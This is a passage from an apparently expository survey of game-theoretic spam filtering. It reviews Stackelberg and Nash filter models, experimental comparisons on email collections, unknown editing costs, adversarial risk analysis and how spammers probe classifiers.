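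Early models in this field also assumed that a given change is equally hard for everyone and that the decision-maker knows how hard it is. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops both assumptions and lets the decision-maker learn from how people respond.

In the simplest case, the best reply to strategic applicants is to raise the standard. For email, suppose that every sender behaves like the earlier spammer who counted errors, and lowers his score to the threshold if it is no more than 1.15 away. If the provider lowers its threshold from 0 to −1.15, everyone who started below zero can still reach it, and nobody who started above zero will try. The filter then classifies every email correctly, but some honest senders have to make changes they shouldn't need to make.

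This remedy depends on honest people adjusting to the stricter threshold. Legitimate mail stays as it is, so the threshold would block every legitimate message scoring between −1.15 and 0. A provider can't simply copy the solution from lending or admissions, and has to weigh those blocked messages against the spam the threshold stops.

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the data they are about. In this field, a model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, and optimal if it has the lowest loss once people have reacted to it. In the one-message game, a weight of 0.704 is stable and a weight of 0.547 is optimal. A provider that retrains until its weight stops changing will reach 0.704 and may mistake it for the optimal weight.

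How often each side updates can also decide who leads. If a provider retrains much faster than spammers adapt, it soon trains the filter on each new disguise. The spammer then has to choose his disguise with the retrained filter in mind, which makes him the leader even though the filter was running first. In the one-message game, both sides do worse when the spammer leads than when the filter does. A provider that can predict the spammer's reply might therefore do better to choose weights that anticipate it and then keep them fixed for a while.

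More recent work moves away from the linear filter and its single threshold. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) studies classifiers for which the best response is no longer a move along one weight vector. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) examines whether similar people get similar decisions. A sharp threshold makes that difficult because two applicants may have almost the same data, yet only one of them finds the required change worthwhile.

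## Do filters trained this way catch more spam?

Filter weights that work best against a modelled spammer help a provider only if real spammers behave roughly as the model predicts. Most tests train a filter on the oldest mail in a collection and measure its errors on later mail. If spammers changed their messages in the meantime, a filter trained against the modelled spammer should make fewer errors than an ordinary one.

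### Four collections of email

Brückner and Scheffer ran tests of this kind on four large collections in 2011.

| Collection | Messages | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 | An email service provider |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 | Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap |
| Private | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 | The researchers' own mail and newsletters |
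| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | April to July 2007 | A public test collection |

(A spam trap is an address that exists only to attract spam. TREC is the Text Retrieval Conference, which the American standards institute NIST organises.)

They set aside the 4,000 oldest messages in each collection for training. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from these, trained every type of filter on that sample, and repeated this 20 times with new draws. They split the remaining mail into 20 consecutive periods and compared the filters in each, which makes 80 comparisons for every pair of filters. A filter won a comparison if it did significantly better at the 5% level.

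They scored the filters by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks). In 2012, Brückner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the same four collections and added the Nash support vector machine. The table gives wins first and losses second.

| Filter | Test | Against an ordinary support vector machine | Against logistic regression |
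|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic spammer | 2011 | 69–6 | 57–5 |
| Stackelberg, linear spammer | 2011 | 54–6 | 48–6 |
| Nash logistic regression | 2011 | 72–0 | 72–0 |
| Nash logistic regression | 2012 | 57–8 | 59–5 |
| Nash support vector machine | 2012 | 65–2 | 71–2 |

Every game filter in the table beat both ordinary filters far more often than it lost to them. The order of play made much less difference. The Stackelberg filter with a logistic spammer won 16 comparisons against the Nash filter, lost 14, and showed no significant difference in the other 50. Against the two ordinary filters, the Nash filter won 144 comparisons and lost none, while the Stackelberg filter won 126 and lost 11. These results give a provider no clear reason to prefer the Stackelberg weights, even though spammers can test a filter before they write.

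The 80 comparisons are not independent. Within a collection, the same 20 trained filters are tested on all 20 periods, so a filter that suits the collection can win many comparisons for a single reason. The significance test also accounts only for the random choice of 400 training messages, so it can't show whether a fifth collection would give the same result.

Another reason for caution is that details unrelated to game theory can evidently produce dozens of significant wins. Of the two ordinary filters, logistic regression beat the support vector machine 44 times and lost 6 times in the 2011 paper, but won only 2 times and lost 40 in the 2012 paper, on the same collections. The researchers tuned their filters differently in the two papers, which may explain the reversal. The game filters came out ahead in both papers, which is stronger evidence of an advantage than either paper's count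 alone.

### A better score may not mean more blocked spam

The F-measure combines missed spam and blocked legitimate mail, which providers don't regard as equally bad. Suppose 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages arrive. One filter blocks 900 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, while another blocks 820 spam messages and 2 legitimate ones. Both have an F-measure of 0.90, but most providers would choose the second because the first blocks 50 times as much legitimate mail.

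Brückner and his co-authors weighted all messages equally in these tests because they didn't know how much harm each error would do. Their models let a provider give legitimate mail more weight, but the experiments don't show how the filters would compare under that weighting. A filter may win by blocking more spam, by blocking less legitimate mail, or by improving on one enough to outweigh a loss on the other.

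### More training mail, less advantage

On TREC 2007, most of the filters performed about equally well. The Nash filter and the two Stackelberg filters in the table had a slight advantage in the 2011 paper, as did the Nash support vector machine in the 2012 paper. Both papers attribute the small differences to the collection covering only three months. The later mail probably resembles the training mail, so a filter gains little by preparing for change.

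The advantage also depends on how much mail the provider can train on. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 50 to 3,200 messages from the provider's mail. Except for the version for a hostile spammer, the game filters significantly outperformed the ordinary ones, but the gap narrowed as the training set grew, while the differences in running time widened. The game filter with a linear spammer was clearly the fastest of the game filters. The 2012 tests showed the same pattern, and Brückner and colleagues conclude that the benefit is greatest for small to medium samples.

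Large providers have plenty of labelled mail. The 400 messages in each training run were less than half a percent of what Hotmail asked its volunteers to label in a day. The tests stop at 3,200 messages, and the advantage may be very small at Hotmail's scale. The experiments are closer to the situation of a company that filters only its own mail, or a provider entering a new language.

Part of the game models' advantage in small samples may come from their heavier regularisation rather than from correctly predicting spammers' tricks. Regularisation helps a filter avoid fitting chance patterns, and so does more old mail, which could explain why the gap narrows as the sample grows. More old mail shouldn't do much to replace a correct prediction of tricks that spammers have yet to invent, although a larger sample may include more of the words they will later switch to.

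### Choosing the editing price from recent mail

Training a game filter requires a value for the editing penalty ρ. A provider might try several values on its most recent mail, which should contain some of the changes spammers have made. Brückner and colleagues tested this idea in 2012. They trained Nash filters on samples from the oldest 2,000 messages, tuned the settings on a sample of the next 2,000, and checked which settings would have worked best on all later messages.

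The method set the regulariser r close to its best value in all four collections, but it failed for the editing penalty ρ. Changing ρ had almost no effect on the F-measure for the recent mail, although r and ρ together had a much stronger effect for the later mail. The researchers concluded that a provider can hardly estimate ρ without labelled mail from the future or some other knowledge of the spammer.

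For the main comparison, they therefore fixed the price at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine for every collection. This makes the 2012 results more useful to a provider, because the filters did better in most comparisons without a price tailored to each collection. It also means the tests provide little evidence that the chosen price describes real spammers.

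### A spammer who plays the equilibrium

One can't tell from later mail whether its senders played an equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues also simulated a spammer who played one. He computed his equilibrium changes from his own sample of 400 old messages, and the filter learned from a different sample. The table gives the average F-measure over 100 repetitions for ordinary logistic regression and its Nash version.

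| Collection | Ordinary, unaltered mail | Nash, unaltered mail | Ordinary, altered mail | Nash, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter did better on altered mail in every collection and worse on unaltered mail. On the provider's mail, it gained 0.013 in F-measure if the spammer played the equilibrium and lost 0.033 if he changed nothing. If those were the only two possibilities, a provider that wanted the highest average F-measure would need to be at least 72% sure of equilibrium play to choose the Nash filter. The threshold is 65% for the private mail, but only 14% for the mailing lists and TREC 2007, because the Nash filter lost so little on unaltered mail there.

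The Nash support vector machine protected against altered spam with a smaller loss on unaltered mail. On the provider's mail, it scored 0.016 lower than the ordinary version when nothing was altered and 0.011 higher when the spammer played the equilibrium. On TREC 2007, it scored slightly higher than the ordinary version even on unaltered mail.

This test favours the Nash filter because the spammer has exactly the aims and the penalty for editing that the filter was trained against. But it may also overstate how well ordinary logistic regression does, because the spammer's changes are his best response to a Nash filter and he doesn't adjust them for the ordinary one. A spammer who studied the ordinary filter's weights would probably make it perform worse.

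### Testing year by year

Benfield and colleagues tested their 2024 model over a longer period, using 68,338 messages from the TREC collections dated 1993 to 2007. They trained on the 2,000 earliest messages, described each by the presence or absence of 1,000 common words, and tested the filters on each later year. The model's spammer generated extra spam for training, equal to 5% to 25% of the spam already there.

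They chose a measure called P4, which also measures how well the filter recognises legitimate mail. A filter that blocks everything can have a high F-measure when most mail is spam, but its P4 is zero. P4 still doesn't account for the fact that one kind of error may do more harm than the other. In the example with 1,000 messages of each kind, the two filters score 0.90 and 0.91.

Up to 2001, the new filter never did better than ordinary logistic regression and generally did worse. It did noticeably better in later years, while the ordinary filter declined steadily. Benfield and his co-authors expected the poor early results because the generated spam doesn't resemble the early mail. A provider using such a filter would accept more errors at first in return for fewer later, which makes sense only if it can't retrain the filter in the meantime.

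In each year from 2003 onwards, the new filter also beat Brückner and Scheffer's for at least one amount of generated spam. This is a weak result, because a provider has to choose the amount before seeing that year's mail. Small amounts, 5% or 7.5%, worked best, and 25% gave the worst result in every year but 2003. The results also depended heavily on where the search for the weights started. Starting with generated spam that resembled a sample of real messages was the most reliable approach.

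The 2025 version, which limits how far a message's meaning may change, was much less sensitive to the starting point. Benfield and colleagues trained it from 100 random starts for each of several settings and compared the median yearly scores with those of ordinary logistic regression. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of P4 scores ranged from 0.007 to 0.021. If that distance covers all the test years together, the median score differed from logistic regression's by at most about 0.02 in any one year. Scores rose in some years and fell in others. Letting the spammer alter ten messages instead of one or two gave the best results in 2001 and 2006, but did worse in 2002 and 2003. The larger improvements in the paper come from picking the best setting for each year.

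Spam made up between 20.7% and 39.4% of each yearly test set, which doesn't match the much steeper rise in its share of all email. The collection is clearly not a plain record of the mail that arrived each year, so differences between its years may partly reflect how its compilers put it together.

### Is it evasion or just different mail?

Later mail differs from earlier mail in many ways that don't involve evasion. Companies advertise new products, people write about new subjects, and those who compile a collection may change their sources. A filter that is less affected by such changes will score higher in these comparisons even if it is no harder to evade.

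TREC 2007 gives some reason to think that this matters. It covers three months, which should have been long enough for evasion to show up in the data, since Hotmail's spammers adapted to some new techniques within a week. Yet the game filters gained little on TREC 2007 and much more on collections that cover several years. Slow changes in the mail would produce this pattern. The argument isn't decisive, because the spammers in the collection weren't trying to beat any of the tested filters.

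A more recent experiment shows that the game models can help even when no spammer reacts. In *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025) trained filters on one collection of email and tested them on that collection and three others. The next table compares ordinary logistic regression with Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg model, using logistic losses for both players. It gives the percentage of messages classified correctly, and the last two columns are averages over the three other collections.

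| Training collection | Ordinary, same collection | Stackelberg, same collection | Ordinary, other collections | Stackelberg, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 66.8 | 78.9 |
| TREC 2007 | 95.7 | 97.7 | 44.9 | 69.9 |
| Enron | 95.6 | 94.9 | 63.2 | 70.8 |
| Linguistics list | 91.4 | 91.9 | 39.9 | 66.6 |

The Stackelberg filter was about as accurate as the ordinary one on the collection that supplied its training mail, and on average far more accurate on the others. But the senders on a linguistics mailing list didn't alter their messages in response to a filter trained on Enron's mail, so the improvement there can't come from predicting their response.

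Some of the ordinary filter's failures seem to come from a badly placed threshold. After training on TREC 2007, it classified only 17.3% of the linguistics mail correctly. About 17% of that mail is spam, so a filter that blocked everything would do about as well. A provider that labelled a few local messages and adjusted the threshold might make up much of the difference without modelling the spammer.

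The exception to the average came when filters trained on TREC 2006 were tested on TREC 2007, the combination closest to a provider filtering the next year's mail. The ordinary filter was right 88.5% of the time and the Stackelberg filter 78.9%. With the hinge loss for both players, the two were practically equal, at 89.3% and 89.2%.

Cao and colleagues also propose a new method for solving the game. Their version measures the spammer's edits only along the main directions in which messages vary, and it had the highest average accuracy for three of the four training collections. Since they changed both the method and the measure of editing, it is unclear which change helped.

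### Tests that nobody has run on these filters

In all these tests on later mail, the spammers were trying to get past the filters their targets used at the time, not the filters being tested. A game filter's weights should discourage some edits and provoke others, but old mail contains no record of either effect. Dalvi et al. and Li et al. let a spammer respond to the filter under test, but they simulated the spammer using their own assumptions. To observe a real response, a provider would have to run a game filter on live mail long enough for spammers to notice it.

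The experiments also don't test frequent retraining, the provider's main alternative. Each filter is trained once and then left unchanged, for as long as seven years with the mailing lists. An ordinary filter that learns from new mail every day might do better than a game filter that is never retrained. A provider could also retrain a game filter, which would take more computation, and check whether it still does better than an ordinary filter retrained on the same labels.

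More recent work hasn't filled these gaps. The 2026 experiments by Wei and colleagues compare ways of solving the same game, so they show how fast a provider could compute the weights but don't test whether those weights work better than ones from ordinary training. The newest dated messages in the email tests are from April 2010, long before spammers could use language models to write their mail.

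None of these experiments includes machine-written spam or uses a language model as the filter. The closest is the 2025 test by Benfield and colleagues, which puts a linear filter on top of BERT. Machine-written spam would be a hard test, particularly for the older models. A program can reword an entire advertisement with almost no effort, but a squared distance between word lists would count that many word changes as one of the hardest edits a spammer could make.

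## What if the two sides do not know each other's aims?

In the earlier games, the provider knows the spammer's loss and the penalty ρ he incurs for editing spam. The spammer knows either the filter's weights or enough about the provider's objective to work out an equilibrium. With real mail, neither player is likely to know this much. Brückner and colleagues found that a provider can hardly estimate ρ from recent mail, so it will often use a wrong value.

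### A price that is wrong by a factor of two

Suppose the provider assumes a price of 4 when the true price is 2. It expects a spammer with a linear loss to send x' = x − w/4, but he sends x' = x − w/2. His edits are twice as large as predicted, so the score falls by ||w||²/2 instead of ||w||²/4. With the weights of 2, 1.5 and −1.5 used earlier, the provider expects the score of "free money" to drop from 2.5 to 0.38, which would keep the message blocked, but the score drops to −1.75 and the message gets through.

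The margin in the hinge loss gives some protection. A provider that plans for a price of 4 tries to give spam an original score of at least 1 + ||w||²/4, so that it ends at 1 or above. The spammer actually lowers the score by ||w||²/2, so a message with exactly that original score ends at 1 − ||w||²/4, and the filter still blocks it if ||w||² is below 4. In the example filter ||w||² is 8.5, so the message ends at −1.13 and gets through.

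A provider that assumes the wrong price also chooses the wrong weights. If it commits first, it should act as if its regulariser were r + P/ρ, where P is the total pull of the spam. Assuming too high a price makes P/ρ too small and the weights too large. In the earlier game with one spam message, where the true price was 2, a provider that assumed 4 would choose a weight of 0.635 instead of 0.547. It would expect a cost of 0.209 but end up with 0.261. The correct weight would have given a cost of 0.256, so the mistake affects the provider's forecast of its cost much more than the cost itself. If both players move at once, the same mistake makes the weight slightly too small, at 0.699 rather than 0.704.

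A wrong cost estimate can do far more damage on other data than it does in that game. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies people who change their features to get a favourable decision. A cost matrix sets the relative cost of changing each feature. For any two different cost matrices, the paper constructs data on which each matrix has a perfect linear classifier, but any classifier that is perfect under one matrix can be wrong half the time under the other.

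They chose those data to be as bad as possible, so they also studied two classes with bell-shaped distributions. If the class averages lie two standard deviations on either side of the ideal boundary, the best classifier gets 2.3% of cases wrong. By their formula, a decision-maker who misjudges people's movement by two standard deviations gets 25% wrong.

Errors in the price matter most for features that are easy to change, because the distance the spammer moves a feature depends on one divided by its price. For a linear-loss spammer and a word with a weight of 1.5, the score falls by about an extra 0.01 if the price of changing the word is 3.9 instead of 4, but by an extra 11.25 if the price is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

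Legitimate mail doesn't change in the spam game, and with a linear spammer and the hinge or logistic loss, a lower price means a higher loss on spam whatever the weights are. A provider that knows only that ρ lies between 2 and 8 therefore gets the best worst-case result by planning for 2. If the price is 8, it will have blocked some legitimate mail to stop edits that the spammer doesn't make. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn that assuming a very low price can fail in a different setting, where a qualified person whom the classifier wrongly rejects may correct the mistake by changing his features. A classifier that expects too much of such change will reject qualified people who can't change their features that much.

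When all senders can alter their messages, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of plausible costs, and they give efficient algorithms for finding it. The bound on the loss still holds if the costs later change but stay within the set.

### Putting probabilities on the spammer's aims

Planning for the worst price ignores how likely that price is. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, have the provider put probabilities on everything it doesn't know about the spammer. It then forecasts his behaviour by solving his problem many times over:

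1. Train a model such as naive Bayes on unaltered mail, to estimate how common each message is in spam and in legitimate mail.
2. When a message x' arrives, list the originals that a spammer could have turned into x'.
3. For each original, draw the spammer's gains and losses, his editing cost and his appetite for risk at random. Also draw his estimate of the chance that the filter will block each version. Find his best edit for that draw, and repeat 1,000 times.
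4. Take the share of draws in which he chooses x' as the probability that he would turn this original into x'.
5. Multiply each original's frequency in spam by that probability, and add up the results to get the frequency of x' in altered spam.
6. Block or deliver the message, whichever gives the provider the higher expected utility.

The resulting filter is nonlinear, as is the adjusted filter of Dalvi and his co-authors. Their filter is the special case in which every probability in step 4 is 0 or 1.

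In the invented example used for that filter, one blatant advertisement made up 10% of spam, and its easiest disguise was a message that made up 0.1% of the original spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail. Suppose the simulated spammer picks this disguise in 70% of the draws, picks another in 20%, and leaves the advertisement undisguised in 10%. The odds that the disguised message is spam are then 7.1 to 0.5, or about 14 to 1. The undisguised advertisement still counts as 1% of spam, so a filter using these draws blocks it unless it is also common in legitimate mail, whereas Dalvi's filter would have delivered it.

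The hardest quantity for the provider to guess is the spammer's estimate of whether the filter will block him. That estimate depends on what he thinks the provider expects him to do, which depends on what he thinks the provider thinks he believes, and so on. Naveiro and his co-authors stop after one step by centring the spammer's estimate on the filter's probability that the message is spam, with a spread that the provider can adjust.

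They tested the method on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a simulated spammer who could add one word to a message. When both kinds of error counted equally and the spread was small, the filter classified 91.9% of the altered mail correctly, against 76.1% for naive Bayes. It missed 17.7% of the spam instead of 50%, and blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail. (The published table has naive Bayes blocking 68% of legitimate mail, but only 6.8% would fit its accuracy.)

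The next table gives their results when the spammer could add up to two words. To save time, the risk-analysis filter examined only a sample half as large as the list of possible originals.

| Collection | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Spam missed, risk analysis | Legitimate mail blocked, naive Bayes | Legitimate mail blocked, risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 60.1% | 18.7% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
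| Enron | 100% | 30.5% | 28.3% | 13.2% |
| Linguistics list | 100% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

Naive Bayes is a weak baseline here, since adding two words got all the spam past it in two of the collections. More surprisingly, on Spambase the new filter did better on altered mail than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. This is partly because the new filter, like Dalvi's, treats legitimate mail that looks like unaltered spam as less suspicious. A provider would get this benefit only if real spammers were as predictable as the simulated one.

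The experiment also gave the provider very good information. Its guess for the spammer's gain from a delivered message had a mean of 5, the true value, and a standard deviation of only 0.1. Its guess for the cost of adding a word ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, around a true cost of 0.5.

Naveiro and colleagues tested what happens when the spammer's estimate of his chance of being blocked differs from what the provider assumes. Accuracy stayed above 87% in every case. A filter built on an exact value for that estimate did about as well as one that allowed for uncertainty when the spammer behaved as expected, but did worse when he strayed further. A provider that overstated its uncertainty also lost accuracy against a predictable spammer. None of these tests used an editing penalty that was wrong by a factor of two.

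Running the simulation for every incoming message takes a lot of computing. With n words there are 2ⁿ possible edits, so the provider has to restrict the edits it considers or sample the originals. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) instead simulate attacks during training and fit the classifier to them, so it needs no simulation when a message arrives. Their method applies to classifiers whose gradients can be computed, including logistic regression.

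### Several types of spammer in one game

An analyst using adversarial risk analysis advises one side and treats the other side's actions as random events. In the Bayesian game of Roussillon and Loiseau, both sides choose strategically, but the provider doesn't know which type of spammer it faces, only how likely each type is. A spammer of type i gains Uᵢ(v) if message v gets through and loses Dᵢ(v) if the filter blocks it.

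They assume that whatever the spammer gains, the provider loses. The provider also loses from blocking legitimate mail, but the argument that Dritsoula and colleagues used for a single known attacker shows that the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one. The provider's equilibrium strategy is therefore a minimax strategy. Adversarial risk analysis doesn't require this assumption. It gives each side its own utilities, so the game remains non-zero-sum, with a spammer who wants sales and a provider who wants readable inboxes.

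The zero-sum structure makes the solution simple. The provider chooses one number per type, Gᵢ, the most that it will let a spammer of type i gain on average. It then blocks message v with the smallest probability that keeps every type within its limit. For type i that probability is

(Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ)/(Uᵢ(v) + Dᵢ(v))

and the provider uses the largest of these values, or zero if they are all negative. Suppose an advertiser would gain 2 from a certain message and a phisher 6, and each would lose 2 if the filter blocked it. If the limits are 1 for the advertiser and 2 for the phisher, the two probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5, so the provider blocks the message half the time. Lower limits leave spammers with less but block more legitimate mail.

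The provider needs only a sample of labelled mail and the payoffs for each message to find the best limits. It minimises its average loss over the sample with a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. The probability that this method misses the exact optimum shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, though Roussillon and Loiseau can't say how fast in general.

The provider can also learn the limits as mail arrives. When it finds that a message came from a spammer of type i, it lowers Gᵢ a little, and when a legitimate message was at risk of being blocked, it raises the limit responsible. These adjustments get smaller over time. Roussillon and Loiseau measure performance by regret, the total loss minus what the best fixed filter would have lost once spammers had responded to it. Regret grows at most with the square root of the number of messages, so a hundred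 times as much mail cuts the bound on average regret per message to a tenth.

Both methods require the provider to know what each type of spammer gains and loses, and the online version also requires it to recognise a spammer's type afterwards. The provider can learn from a reader's complaint that a message is spam, but may not learn who profits from it. The main illustration with real data uses card payments instead of email and has only one type of attacker.

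### Learning the price from what spammers do

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* describes a provider that does not know the spammers' editing costs, which differ from one spammer to another. Only spammers alter their messages, and the provider sees each message only as it arrives, then later learns whether it was spam. The provider makes a small random change to its weights before each message and observes the loss. After many trials, it can estimate which way to move the weights to improve the filter, without working out anyone's costs. For legitimate mail, it can calculate this direction exactly because the senders don't react to the filter.

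This learning is slow. When a steady share of the mail is spam, the bound on regret in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* grows as the ¾ power of the number of messages, so halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as much mail. The regret bound also grows as the square root of the number of word features. The method also requires spammers to respond to each new set of weights before sending their next message, but real spammers may take a week.

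A provider could estimate ρ itself from a change in weights it was going to make anyway. If a linear-loss spammer sends x − w₁/ρ under the old weights and x − w₂/ρ under the new ones, the difference is (w₁ − w₂)/ρ, and the unknown original x drops out. Suppose the provider raises the weight of "free" from 2 to 2.5, and the share of messages in a campaign that contain "free" falls by 25 percentage points. The estimate of ρ is then 0.5/0.25 = 2. This works only if the campaign is otherwise unchanged and the spammer has had time to discover the new weights.

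*SHERLOC* (2026) presents a framework for inferring an attacker's properties from the attacks a defender has observed. Earlier methods of this kind usually assumed a particular family of attacks, whereas this one learns the structure of the changes from the data. Researchers still commonly assume that the defender knows the attacker's costs. For example, the algorithm in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) requests labels only when necessary, but it needs the cost of manipulation as an input.

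The price of an edit may also depend on the filter. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, study university admissions, where this year's criteria affect what tutoring and essay coaching cost next year. Their decision-maker knows today's costs but only a range for tomorrow's, and the range depends on today's classifier. In their simulations, a decision-maker that considered its effect on future costs accepted a worse result in the first period for a lower loss overall, partly because its choice made later manipulation more expensive. Similarly, a spam filter that relies heavily on a few words could give someone a reason to write software that disguises those words, which would make that edit cheaper for every spammer who used the software.

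### What a spammer can learn from verdicts

The spammer's ignorance is easier to reduce, because he can send test messages to his own account. Lowd and Meek ask how many he needs. He starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and from each test he learns only whether the message was blocked. If features can take any value and the spam's loss of usefulness is linear in the edits, he can find a disguise that comes as close as he likes to the smallest possible loss. If each word is either present or absent and every change counts equally, he can find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

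In both cases the number of tests is polynomial, meaning it grows like a fixed power of the number of features instead of doubling with each new one. Lowd and Meek tried their attack on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with more than 250,000 features. The attacker had a list of 23,000 English words in one version and 1,000 in two others. The short lists worked almost as well, and the researchers judged the number of tests reasonable.

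A spammer who learns only from the filter's verdicts can't work out the overall size of its weights, because halving all the weights and the intercept changes no decision. He therefore can't follow the linear response x' = x − w/ρ, and shrinking the whole filter protects the provider no better against him than against the spammer who counts errors.

Secrecy may slow the spammer down. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines people who know only part of a classifier, but quotes an earlier warning that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn from the decisions they see. Hiding the filter may also be undesirable. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the party that runs the classifier sometimes does better to reveal it fully. The one-message game shows why this can also be true of spam. A provider that commits to a weight of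 0.547 has a loss of 0.256 if the spammer sees the weight. If he can't see it and prepares for the simultaneous-play weight of 0.704, he edits more, and the provider's loss rises to 0.283.

### Spammers who make mistakes, and spammers who differ

A spammer may know the filter and still respond badly. *A Game Model for Adversarial Classification in Spam Filtering* (2012) objects that Stackelberg models require a follower who plays optimally, while a real spammer has limited rationality and an incomplete view of the filter. The experiment by Li and colleagues supports this objection, since its volunteers did much worse than the simulated spammer.

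Some mistakes are easy to include in the linear model. A spammer who makes only half the edits that would be best for him behaves exactly like a perfect one with twice the editing price, so the provider doesn't need to know which he is. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) describes a cautious evader who holds back because being detected would hurt him badly. In the linear model, he too would look like a spammer with a higher editing price.

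Suppose instead that the spammer makes random mistakes, so that his change to each word is off by an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². These errors don't change his average score, but under the squared loss they add ½σ²||w||² per message to the filter's expected loss. This term has the same form as the regulariser, so the provider should choose smaller weights when spammers are erratic.

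The single "spammer" also stands for thousands of senders with different prices. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld still use one cost for everyone, as the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out. Suppose half the spam comes from senders with a price of 2 and half from those with a price of 6. A provider that plans for the average price of 4 expects "free money" to end at 0.38 and stay blocked. The senders with a price of 2 lower it to −1.75 and get through, while the others lower it only to 1.08.

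Even the average score is lower than the provider expects. The fall depends on 1/ρ, which averages one third for these two groups, the same as if every spammer had a ρ of 3. The same holds for one spammer whose ρ is equally likely to be 2 or 6, so a provider in doubt should plan for a ρ below its average guess. It should also count messages instead of senders, because the spammers who can edit most easily gain the most from sending more, and their share of the mail may be much larger than their share of the spammers.
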